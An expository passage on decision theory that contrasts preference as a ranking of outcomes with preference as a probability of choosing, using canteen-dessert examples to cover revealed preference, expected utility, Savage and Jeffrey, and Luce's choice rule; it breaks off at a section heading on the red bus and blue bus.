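# Preference as a ranking of outcomes and preference as a probability of choosing

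## The two definitions side by side

Economists, psychologists and philosophers build theories on preference, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. "She prefers A to B" can mean that she ranks outcome A above outcome B, or that she is more likely to choose A than B. People mostly choose what they rank higher, so using the two meanings interchangeably usually causes no confusion. But if someone ranks A higher and regularly chooses B, she prefers A under the first definition and B under the second.

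Maya eats lunch at a canteen that offers fruit or cake for dessert. She ranks fruit above cake because she thinks a lunch that ends with fruit is better than one that ends with cake. Yet she takes cake on 56 days in 100 and fruit on the rest. If we treat those shares as probabilities, she has a 0.56 chance of taking cake on any given day. Maya therefore prefers fruit under the ranking definition and cake under the probability definition. She may take cake because of haste, habit or its smell, but both descriptions are true whatever the cause.

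### Rankings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it is someone's own evaluation, not a claim about what is better in itself, and comparative because it sets one item against another. It is safer to say that a person ranks outcomes, the ways things might turn out, than to say that she ranks bundles of goods, as economists often do. Whether she prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks, for example, depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Philosophers call an outcome described in every detail a possible world.

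Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y by her lights". This relation is a ranking if it has two properties:

- Completeness: for any outcomes x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

When x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, she strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. When both hold, x and y tie.

Real people's preferences can be incomplete or intransitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. Someone asked whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct may have no answer, not even that the two are equally bad, so her preferences are incomplete. The other example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups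 and holds them equally good, yet she prefers the first cup to the last, so her preferences are intransitive. Whether such cases show that she is irrational, or only that she cannot taste finely enough, is open to dispute. Economists mostly assume that preferences are complete and transitive anyway.

### Choice probabilities

A menu is the set of options open to a person on one occasion. A choice function specifies the one option she would take from each possible menu. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use choice functions to describe behaviour and keep them separate from preference, which they define as a mental attitude. In their example, a complete description of a job seeker's behaviour covers which job she would take if every job in the world were open to her and which she would take from any shorter list of offers, even though she will never see most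 of these menus.

Maya's choices don't fit a choice function, because she takes different desserts from the same menu on different days. A stochastic choice function can describe them by giving, for every menu M and every option x on it, the probability P(x | M) that she chooses x. The probabilities on each menu add up to 1. For Maya, P(cake | {fruit, cake}) = 0.56 and P(fruit | {fruit, cake}) = 0.44. An ordinary choice function is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

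Suppose that the canteen adds yoghurt. There are 13 ways to rank the three desserts: six without ties, three with two desserts tied at the top, three with two tied at the bottom, and one with all three tied. A stochastic choice function on the same desserts has five free numbers. Each of the three menus with two desserts has one, since the two probabilities must add up to 1, and the menu with all three has two. Each number can be anywhere from 0 to 1, as long as the two for the full menu add up to no more than 1, so there are infinitely many stochastic choice functions.

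A ranking and a stochastic choice function are different kinds of object, and each contains information that the other lacks. A colleague who takes cake on 97 days in 100 has a different stochastic choice function from Maya's, but no ranking records the difference unless someone adds a utility scale and a model that turns utilities into probabilities. A ranking, in turn, can include outcomes that nobody could ever be offered as a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have preferences about winning a particular lottery prize, or even about how Paradise is laid out. There is no probability of choosing these outcomes because there is never an occasion to choose them.

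One can still derive an ordering from the probabilities. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki state a condition, Acyclicity, under which an option that is more likely to be chosen than another on one menu is more likely to be chosen on every menu that contains both, so the options form a single order. This order has the same mathematical form as a ranking of desserts, but it is based on how likely Maya is to take each one, so it places cake above fruit.

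### Revealed preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice. Earlier economists had explained what people buy by the pleasure, or utility, it gives them, which nobody could measure accurately. Samuelson wanted to start afresh, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought, and an observer can identify that preference without access to her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him in eliminating mental states. His method did spread widely, and Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes it as a broad programme that contains several sharply different theories.

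For the method to yield a ranking, the choices have to be consistent in a particular way. Economists know the requirement as Sen's condition alpha, after Amartya Sen:

*If a person chooses x from a menu, she also chooses x from every smaller menu that contains x.*

A person's choice function satisfies alpha if removing options she would not have chosen never changes her choice. It is a theorem that if her choice function over a finite set of options satisfies alpha, there is exactly one strict ranking (one without ties) in which the option she chooses from each menu ranks highest on that menu.

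The proof in Osborne and Rubinstein builds the ranking from her choices. She takes a₁ from the full set of options, a₂ from those that remain, and so on until none are left. The ranking lists the options in that order, and it fits all her choices. For any menu, let aₘ be the option on it that comes earliest in the sequence. Everything else on the menu comes later, so the menu is part of the set {aₘ, aₘ₊₁, ..., aₙ}, from which she took aₘ. By alpha, she also takes aₘ from the smaller menu. No other strict ranking fits, because her choice from each pair fixes which of the two ranks higher. Conversely, someone who always takes the top option of a strict ranking satisfies alpha, because the best option on a menu is still the best when other options are removed.

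The theorem is trivial unless the ranking is strict. If the chosen option only had to be among the best, a ranking with all the options tied would fit any choices. To recover ties, an observer needs a record that lists, for each menu, every option the person has not ruled out, and another consistency condition besides alpha.

Three of Maya's colleagues, who each always take the same dessert from the same menu, show how the theorem works and how it fails.

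| Menu | Ben takes | Cara takes | Dev takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, cake, yoghurt | fruit | fruit | cake |
| fruit, cake | fruit | fruit | fruit |
| fruit, yoghurt | fruit | yoghurt | fruit |
| cake, yoghurt | cake | cake | cake |
| Strict ranking that fits | fruit ≻ cake ≻ yoghurt | none | none |

Ben takes fruit from the full menu. Alpha then requires him to take fruit from both pairs that contain it, and he does. When fruit is removed, he takes cake, so the recipe gives fruit ≻ cake ≻ yoghurt.

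Cara chooses as Ben does, except that she takes yoghurt from the pair of fruit and yoghurt. This breaks alpha, because she takes fruit when all three are available. A ranking that fitted her choices from pairs would need fruit above cake, cake above yoghurt and yoghurt above fruit, which contradicts transitivity. Dev makes the same choices from pairs as Ben, so Ben's ranking fits them. But Dev takes cake from the full menu, so a ranking would need cake above fruit, and his choice from fruit and cake puts it below.

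With three options there are 24 possible choice functions, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of them fit a ranking, one for each strict order of the options. Of the other 18, six have circular choices between pairs, as Cara's does. The remaining 12 are like Dev's, where the choices from pairs fit a ranking but the choice from the full menu is not that ranking's top option.

People do make choices like Dev's. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions about cameras. The first offered camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels, and 52% chose B. The second added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16%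 of them chose B from the three cameras but A from the pair, which violates condition alpha.

One defence of alpha is that violating it can cost money. Suppose Dev has a slice of cake and will pay a small fee for any exchange he wants. A dealer offers to swap the cake for fruit. Dev is choosing between the two, so he pays and takes the fruit. The dealer then offers to swap the fruit for either cake or yoghurt. Dev is now choosing among all three, so he pays again and takes the cake. He has his cake back but has paid two fees, and the dealer can repeat the offers. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a dealer can do this to anyone who violates alpha, but they point out that it works only while the victim doesn't notice, and they leave the reader to judge how much it proves.

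Some violations look sensible. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak and orders salmon. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak. His choices violate alpha if "steak" is the same option each time. But a cook who prepares snails probably also knows how to cook a steak, and once the list of outcomes distinguishes good steak from bad, an ordinary ranking fits his choices: good steak, then salmon, then bad steak, with snails and frog's legs at the bottom. Distinguishing outcomes more finely also works for Erna, the polite dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. To her, taking the last piece of fruit is a different outcome from taking one of two pieces.

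This is a reason to rank fully described outcomes rather than items on a menu. But if every change in the menu may count as a change in the outcome, no sequence of choices can violate alpha, so the condition is no longer testable. Someone has to decide which differences matter to the person, and her choices alone do not determine that.

The theorem does not apply to Maya, because she has no choice function. Suppose an observer still applies the simplest rule of revealed preference to her, counting x as at least as good as y if she sometimes takes x when y is available. She took cake on 56 days and fruit on 44, so each counts as at least as good as the other. The rule therefore ranks them as tied, which agrees with neither definition.

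Even when choices are perfectly consistent, the ranking an observer infers from them may not be the chooser's own. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last if none is. If she rates candidates a, b, c and d at −1, −2, 1 and 3, and a rating of 0 is good enough, her choices satisfy alpha and the only strict ranking that fits them is c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a. Yet she rates d above c and a above b. She always chooses c over d because she stops interviewing before she reaches d.

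The recovered ranking is completely reliable for predicting whom this employer will hire, but it is a poor guide to whom she thinks best. Similarly, a canteen manager ordering desserts for the month needs to predict what Maya will do, and should plan with the figure of 0.56. A friend who packs Maya's lunch and wants it to be good by her own standards should include the fruit.

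## Preference as a ranking of outcomes

A friend who packs Maya's lunch may know that Maya ranks fruit above cake and still wonder what to pack on Maya's birthday, or when the only fruit left is a bruised pear. "Fruit" and "cake" each cover many possible outcomes, so we need to specify what Maya is ranking before we can assign numbers to her ranking.

### What a person ranks

Economists often assume that people rank bundles of goods, but how good a bundle is depends on what its owner does with it, as with the wood and the bricks. Some economists have tried to allow for this with household production functions, which describe what a household makes from the goods it buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these functions are very difficult to determine. Most philosophers assume instead that people rank propositions, such as that Maya eats fruit or that it rains.

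Preferences between propositions are harder to interpret because two propositions can be true together. Someone who says she would rather have a dog than a cat has not said what she thinks of having both. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who published one of the first logics of preference in 1963, proposed a reading that covers every case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets it out. If she has both animals, she would rather lose the cat than the dog. If she has only a dog, she would rather keep it than swap it for a cat, and if she has only a cat, she would rather swap it for a dog. If she has neither, she would rather get a dog than a cat. Each comparison keeps everything else the same, and the preference must hold whatever the other circumstances are. By this strict standard, if Maya would rather have cake on her birthday, she does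 not prefer fruit to cake, even if she would rather have fruit on the other 364 days.

Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, reaches a similar result by asking whether a man called Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one. The answer depends on whether Jack has just eaten a large dinner, has an upset stomach or is on a diet, and on whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. No ranking of "one scoop" and "two scoops" stays the same through all these changes. Hausman concludes that a stable ranking has to compare complete worlds, such as two that differ only in how many scoops Jack eats at a particular moment. The order of those two worlds cannot change with the circumstances, because the circumstances are already part of each world's description.

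Nobody has such a detailed ranking in mind. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose argument Hausman reports, raises this as an objection. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. She argues that her everyday preferences are between coffee and tea, so the finely divided alternatives of decision theory cannot be the objects of preference in the everyday sense. Hausman accepts that complete worlds are an idealisation, but replies that one need only divide the alternatives as far as the case requires, which here means separating mornings when calm matters from mornings when it doesn't. That is enough for most purposes. Maya's "fruit" and "cake" can stand for two lunches on an ordinary working day that differ only in dessert.

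A person's ranking of two worlds can help to explain her choices even if nobody will ever choose between those worlds. For example, a voter may rank a world in which one candidate wins above a world in which the other does. Hausman points out that this ranking explains her vote, although no single voter chooses the winner. The voter may rank the worlds this way even if she knows that the result will make no difference to her own life.

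### Ordinal utility

A utility function u gives each outcome a number. It represents a person's ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If a ranking of finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, one such function sets u(x) to the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, including x itself. This gives Ben, who ranks fruit above cake and cake above yoghurt, utilities of 3 for fruit, 2 for cake and 1 for yoghurt.

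Counting how many outcomes each outcome is at least as good as always gives numbers that match the ranking. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as high as y's. If x ≽ y fails, then y ≽ x by completeness, so every outcome counted for x is also counted for y. The count for y also includes y itself, which is not counted for x, so y's count is higher.

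Conversely, someone whose comparisons are incomplete or intransitive has no utility function in this sense, because any two numbers are comparable and their order is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states both directions as one theorem. The count shows that every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function, so the same encyclopedia's article on preferences is mistaken in claiming that some do not. Its example is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Someone might rank meals by healthiness and let taste decide only between equally healthy ones. Such a ranking can lack a utility function only if there are infinitely many meals. It does lack one if both qualities vary continuously, because each level of healthiness would need its own separate stretch of the number line, and the line does not have room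 for them all.

Ordinal utilities record only the order of the outcomes. Ben's 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by 1,000, 2 and −5. In general, if f is an increasing function, meaning that it gives larger outputs for larger inputs, then f(u) represents the same ranking as u. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether Ben's step from yoghurt to cake is as big as his step from cake to fruit.

Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless for the same reason. Suppose one box is equally likely to contain a prize with utility 2 or 4, and another is equally likely to contain a prize with utility 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first box looks better. But changing the 5 to 10 would keep the prizes in the same order and raise the second average to 5, making the second box look better.

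### Cardinal utility

In 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the distances between utilities a meaning by having people compare sure outcomes with lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known chances. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did the same in 1944.

Suppose Maya ranks a lunch that ends with fruit (A) above one that ends with cake (B), and ranks both above one without dessert (C). She compares the cake with a sealed box that contains fruit with probability p and is otherwise empty. She ranks the box above the cake if p is nearly 1 and below it if p is nearly 0. Suppose she ranks the two equally when p is 0.7. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the expected utility of the box, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Because she ranks the cake and the box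 equally, u(B) = 0.7.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If A gets 50 and C gets 20 instead, B has to get 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A (fruit) | 1 | 50 |
| B (cake) | 0.7 | 41 |
| C (no dessert) | 0 | 20 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.3 | 9 |
| Difference between B and C | 0.7 | 21 |
| First difference divided by the second | 3/7 | 3/7 |

Each number on the second scale is 30 times the number on the first, plus 20. Any other positive multiplier and any other added constant would also preserve the ratio of the differences. The ratio of the utilities changes, however, because B's utility is 0.7 times A's on the first scale and 0.82 times A's on the second. Temperature works the same way. A rise of 20 °C is twice a rise of 10 °C, even when both are converted to Fahrenheit, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

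The 0.7 is the probability that the box contains fruit, not the probability that Maya chooses anything. The construction doesn't use her probability of choosing fruit over cake at the canteen, which is 0.44. Even if she judges the cake and the box equally good, she wouldn't necessarily take each half the time. She might take the cake every time out of habit. Building a cardinal scale from choice frequencies is a different construction with different assumptions.

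So far the example has assumed that Maya judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions, or axioms, on her ranking of lotteries. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well. The other two are new:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.
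- Independence: if two lotteries are altered in the same way, by giving each the same chance of turning into the same third lottery, the better one is still better, and a tie is still a tie.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also treated a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same overall chances. They proved that a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value represents that ranking. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

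Replacing prizes shows why. Suppose Maya compares an even chance of fruit or cake with a 0.8 chance of fruit and otherwise nothing. By independence, she can replace the cake in the first lottery with the sealed box, which is exactly as good and gives a 0.7 chance of fruit. She then has a 0.5 chance of fruit outright and a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of fruit through the box, for a total of 0.85. Both lotteries now offer only fruit or nothing, and the first gives the better chance of fruit. The same method reduces any lottery over her three lunches to a single chance of the best one, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility on the first scale.

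Continuity and independence both have critics. Many people feel that no chance of dying, however small, would be worth taking for ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and each lottery pays as follows:

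| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and also prefer L3 to L4. Expected utility cannot fit both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the amounts of money. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, so expected utility favours L2 only if 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). L3 and L4 also pay the same as each other on those tickets, and expected utility favours L3 only if the inequality is reversed. Someone with these preferences may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all four lotteries, which gives her ordinal utilities for them but not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for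 money. One reply is that expected utility can fit both preferences if the outcomes are described more finely, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing.

### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Maya's 0.7 can be read as placing cake seven tenths of the way from no dessert to fruit in desirability only if we assume that she values a lottery at its expected desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on this assumption when it explains the numbers as distances on a scale of desirability. But Maya might dislike risk. Getting cake instead of nothing might improve her lunch by as much as getting fruit instead of cake, which would put cake halfway up the scale, and she might still refuse to give up a guaranteed cake for less than a 0.7 chance of fruit. A colleague who is indifferent to risk, and for whom cake is seven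 tenths of the way up, would rank every lottery over the three lunches as she does. The theorem assigns them the same utilities, so their comparisons of lotteries cannot show which of them dislikes risk.

The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* takes the strict view that these utilities are cardinal only with respect to lotteries. To find out more about Maya, one would need a second scale that measures differences in preference without lotteries, for example from her judgements about which of two improvements is greater. In *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for such a scale to differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's only in its zero and unit. The four axioms alone therefore don't guarantee that a person's two scales match in this way.

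Both readings give the same predictions about how Maya ranks lotteries, because the 0.7 already reflects both her caution and the strength of her preference. Which reading is right does matter to someone who wants to know how much worse her lunch is when she gets cake. Neither reading allows comparisons between people. Two people could both have utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, even if one loves the best outcome and the other finds it only the least bad of the three.

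### From outcomes to acts

The chances in a lottery are known, but people usually have to act on their own beliefs about what will happen. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He distinguished outcomes, which a person cares about, from states of the world, which she cannot control and may be uncertain about. An act assigns an outcome to each state.

Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, leads to a very comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. With an umbrella the walk is merely comfortable, whatever the weather. Let two walkers both have utilities of 1 for the very comfortable walk, 0.7 for the comfortable one and 0 for the miserable one. If the probability of rain is r, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home is 1 − r, and that of taking it is 0.7. A walker who thinks r is 0.2 ranks leaving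 it at home higher, at 0.8 against 0.7. A walker who thinks r is 0.4 ranks taking it higher, at 0.7 against 0.6. Their rankings of outcomes are identical and their rankings of acts are opposite. In general, the expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s, and P(s) is how probable the person thinks each one is.

Savage proved that if a person's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, it determines a unique probability function for her beliefs and a cardinal utility for her outcomes. But she has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk even when it doesn't rain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Savage's system. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), he argues that choice ought to reveal preference at least to the extent that what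 a person chooses is among the highest-ranked of the prospects she takes to be her options. Maya fails to meet that standard on 56 days in 100.

In Jeffrey's own theory people rank propositions, and an act is a proposition that a person can make true. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. Its desirability is the average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true:

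Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

Jeffrey's use of averages gives a more lenient reading of everyday preferences than von Wright's account does. If birthdays are rare and cake is only moderately better on them, the average for fruit is still higher, so Maya prefers fruit to cake even though she would rather have cake on her birthday. Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's impossible acts, but its ranking determines less about the person's beliefs than Savage's does. Two probability functions can fit the same ranking and disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable.

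Because acts are propositions, Maya can believe that she will probably take the cake and still rank taking the fruit higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most preferred proposition need not be the most likely to be true, whether it is about the weather or the person's own actions.

### Gaps and cycles

Many people's comparisons don't form a ranking, because some are missing or because they go in a circle. Some gaps close when a person learns more or thinks harder. Others could close in several ways, and nothing about her yet determines which. Still others may never close, perhaps including the one between the pyramids and the giant panda, because she cannot weigh the considerations against each other.

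Being unable to compare two options is different from ranking them equally. Suppose two jobs tie in someone's ranking, and one employer then offers a slightly better desk. By transitivity, she now prefers that job to the other. If she could not compare the jobs to begin with, she may still be unable to compare them after the offer, even though she prefers the job with the better desk to the same job without it. Choice probabilities do not distinguish the two situations as easily, because if she has to accept one of the jobs, there is some probability that she accepts each in either case. This is why completeness seems automatic to people who define preference by choice, but doubtful to those who define it by judgement.

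Jeffrey proposed, and most decision theorists accept, that if a rational person's comparisons are incomplete, they should still be coherently extendible. This means that she could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. Her preferences are then represented by a family of utility functions rather than a single one. The functions all agree wherever she has a strict preference but may disagree elsewhere.

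Cyclic preferences are harder to fit into a ranking. In one example, a buyer compares cars A and B by speed and finds B no worse, compares B and C by safety and finds C no worse, and compares A and C by beauty. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others argue that if different features matter in different comparisons, the results need not be transitive, so she could find A more desirable than C. John Broome disagrees, holding that transitivity is part of what "better" means. He argues that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the outcome should include that change, and if it doesn't, the car should be just as desirable whatever she compares it with.

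The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar claim about preference itself, by analogy with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with numbers, and he thought the same of "preferred to". Numbers can, however, represent preferences whose ties are not transitive. For the coffee drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar, a cup's utility can be defined as minus the number of grains in it, with one cup preferred to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than 50. Neighbouring cups then tie, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

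No such device works for a cycle of strict preferences. If x beats y only when x's utility is higher by some margin, then a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x would require x's utility to be higher than itself, even if the margin differed for every pair. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger against cycles than against intransitive ties. Still, it would be odd to say that a buyer with cyclic preferences has no preferences. She can choose between any two of the cars, and has no best car only when all three are for sale.

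Hausman holds that preferences can violate any of the axioms and still be preferences. In his view, the axioms constrain the concept, because preferences must be something the axioms could be true of, but the definition has to come from elsewhere. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, replies that preferences in economics do not need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. As Hausman describes the alternative, the formal conditions and the way economists explain and predict choices define preference implicitly.

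Completeness and transitivity are not enough to make an order someone's preference. The order of Maya's two desserts by how likely she is to choose each, with cake on top, is also complete and transitive. If meeting those axioms were enough, she would have two opposite preferences between the same desserts, and we would have to look to economists' practice to choose between them.

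## Preference as a probability of choosing

Some economists and psychologists would say that Maya prefers cake, because they define preference by how likely a person is to choose each option. Davidson and Marschak (1958) give a simple version of this definition in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. In it, P(a, b) is the probability that someone who has to choose between a and b takes a. That person absolutely prefers a to b if P(a, b) = 1, stochastically prefers a to b if P(a, b) is above 1/2 but below 1, and is stochastically indifferent if P(a, b) = 1/2. Maya takes cake with probability 0.56, so she stochastically prefers it.

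The American psychologist Duncan Luce also started from choice probabilities in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), and the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy did so for choices between lotteries in 2008. Ryan's *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (2017) adopts Blavatskyy's framework and describes each decision-maker by a collection of choice probabilities rather than by a preference relation.

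### Three readings of the probability

"The probability of cake is 0.56" can be a statement about one person's habits, about a crowd, or about what somebody expects.

Read as a frequency, the probability means that Maya takes cake on 56% of a long run of similar days. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, notes that psychologists and experimental economists use choice probabilities this way, to describe how one individual's choices vary. For a choice that people make only once, such as a first job, the probability describes how often a person would pick an option if she could face the same choice many times without remembering the earlier ones.

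Economists who study demand more often use "preference" to mean the share of a population that prefers one option to another. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, traces how the meaning changed. In 1960 Marschak developed the random utility model to describe one person who faces the same options repeatedly. The person always takes the option with the highest utility, but the utilities vary from one occasion to the next. Later in the 1960s Daniel McFadden applied the model to a population, because economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data on markets.

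The mathematics hardly changed, but we can infer little about any one person from a population share. If 56 of a canteen's 100 customers always take cake and the other 44 always take fruit, the share taking cake is 0.56, although each customer's own probability is 0 or 1. The share would be the same on average if all 100 customers were like Maya and each took cake with probability 0.56. The manager can use the share to decide how many desserts to order, but not to tell whether any customer's choice varies.

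The third reading treats the probability as a predictor's degree of belief, like a forecaster's 56% chance of rain. Suppose Maya is in a hurry on 40% of days. She takes cake on 80% of the hurried days and on 40% of the others, so her overall frequency of taking cake is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Today she has plenty of time. The cashier, who knows only the overall figure, gives cake a probability of 0.56. A friend who knows that she isn't in a hurry gives it 0.40. Both have used their evidence correctly. If preference were a predictor's probability, Maya would prefer cake according to the cashier and fruit according to the friend at the same moment. If the friend told the cashier that Maya had time to spare, Maya's preference according to the cashier would change from cake to fruit, even though nothing about Maya had changed.

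Choosing a single authoritative predictor does not easily rescue this reading. A predictor who knew everything about Maya and the canteen might be certain of her choice every day, and she would then "prefer" whatever she was about to take. If the predictor knows less, someone has to justify where that knowledge stops. A degree of belief is a state of the forecaster rather than of Maya, though it is useful for forecasting her choices.

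The frequency reading has a milder form of the same problem. Maya's frequency of taking cake is 0.80, 0.40 or 0.56 depending on which days count as similar, but the cashier and the friend could agree on all three figures because each is a fact about Maya. Anyone who defines her preference by a frequency only needs to specify the occasions. This is also the reading that competes directly with the ranking definition, because both describe a single person.

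### How much choices vary

The American statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee ran one of the first experiments on repeated choices in 1949. Moscati describes the design in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard started each session with $1 and repeatedly decided whether to accept gambles at poker dice. A player who accepted won a stated amount, from 2.5¢ to $5.07, if five rolled dice beat a displayed hand, and otherwise lost 5¢. The players knew the odds. A typical player accepted more and more often as the prize rose, rather than switching from never to always at one amount. Mosteller and Nogee counted a player as indifferent at the prize he would accept half the time.

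Later experiments found similar variation. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave 80 people the same 100 choices between pairs of lotteries on two days, and about a quarter of the answers changed. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked some questions three times in a row and told participants beforehand that the questions would be repeated. About seven in ten participants still changed at least one answer, which forgetting could hardly explain.

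Indifference seems unlikely to explain all these people's choices. Davidson and Marschak warn that this explanation would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Ryan cites a finding that up to 30% of respondents choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries again, and considers it implausible that indifference explains so much variation. More direct evidence comes from an experiment, reported by He and Natenzon, in which Soltani, De Martino and Camerer recorded thousands of choices between lotteries by 21 Caltech students. In some of the choices, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it was at least as good in both the prize and the chance of winning and better in one of them. The students still took the worse lottery about 5% of the time, and it is hard to believe that they were indifferent between the two.

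### Luce's rule

Psychologists were modelling variable judgements before economists took an interest. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone studied how people compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights. As Moscati explains, the same person could judge the first light brighter on one trial and the second brighter on the next, and Thurstone ranked a light as brighter if people perceived it as brighter more than half the time. In his model, the perceived brightness of each light varies from trial to trial and is normally distributed around an average. If the gap between the two averages equals one standard deviation of the difference in perceived brightness, the person picks the light with the higher average about 84% of the time. The same model applied to choice, with utility in place of brightness, is the probit model.

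Luce made an assumption about menus instead. If no probability is zero, then the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same on every menu that contains both. Let each option x have a weight v(x) proportional to its probability on the full menu. On a smaller menu the ratios stay the same, so each probability must still be proportional to its weight. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which gives Luce's rule:

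P(x | M) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum runs over all the options y on the menu M.

Suppose Finn, another of Maya's colleagues, chooses by this rule with a weight of 6 for fruit, 3 for cake and 1 for yoghurt. The weights add up to 10, so he takes fruit on 60% of days, cake on 30% and yoghurt on 10%. When the yoghurt runs out, fruit is still twice as likely as cake, so he takes fruit two thirds of the time.

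| Menu | Fruit | Cake | Yoghurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, cake, yoghurt | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| fruit, cake | 67% | 33% | – |
| fruit, yoghurt | 86% | – | 14% |
| cake, yoghurt | – | 75% | 25% |

A stochastic choice function for three desserts has five free numbers, but under Luce's rule it has only two. Once an observer knows Finn's probabilities on the full menu, the rule determines his probabilities on every smaller menu.

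The rule is more familiar in its logit form, which replaces each weight with an exponential:

P(x | M) = exp(λu(x)) / Σ exp(λu(y)).

Here u is a utility, and the positive number λ sets how closely choices follow it. If λ is close to 0, every option on the menu is about equally likely. If λ is very large, the person almost always takes the option with the highest utility. For Finn, with λ = 1, the utilities are the natural logarithms of his weights: about 1.79 for fruit, 1.10 for cake and 0 for yoghurt. On a menu of two options the formula depends only on the difference between their utilities:

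P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(x) − u(y)))).

Logit is also a random utility model. On each occasion, a random amount is added to each option's utility, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If these amounts are drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by Luce's rule.

### The red bus and the blue bus

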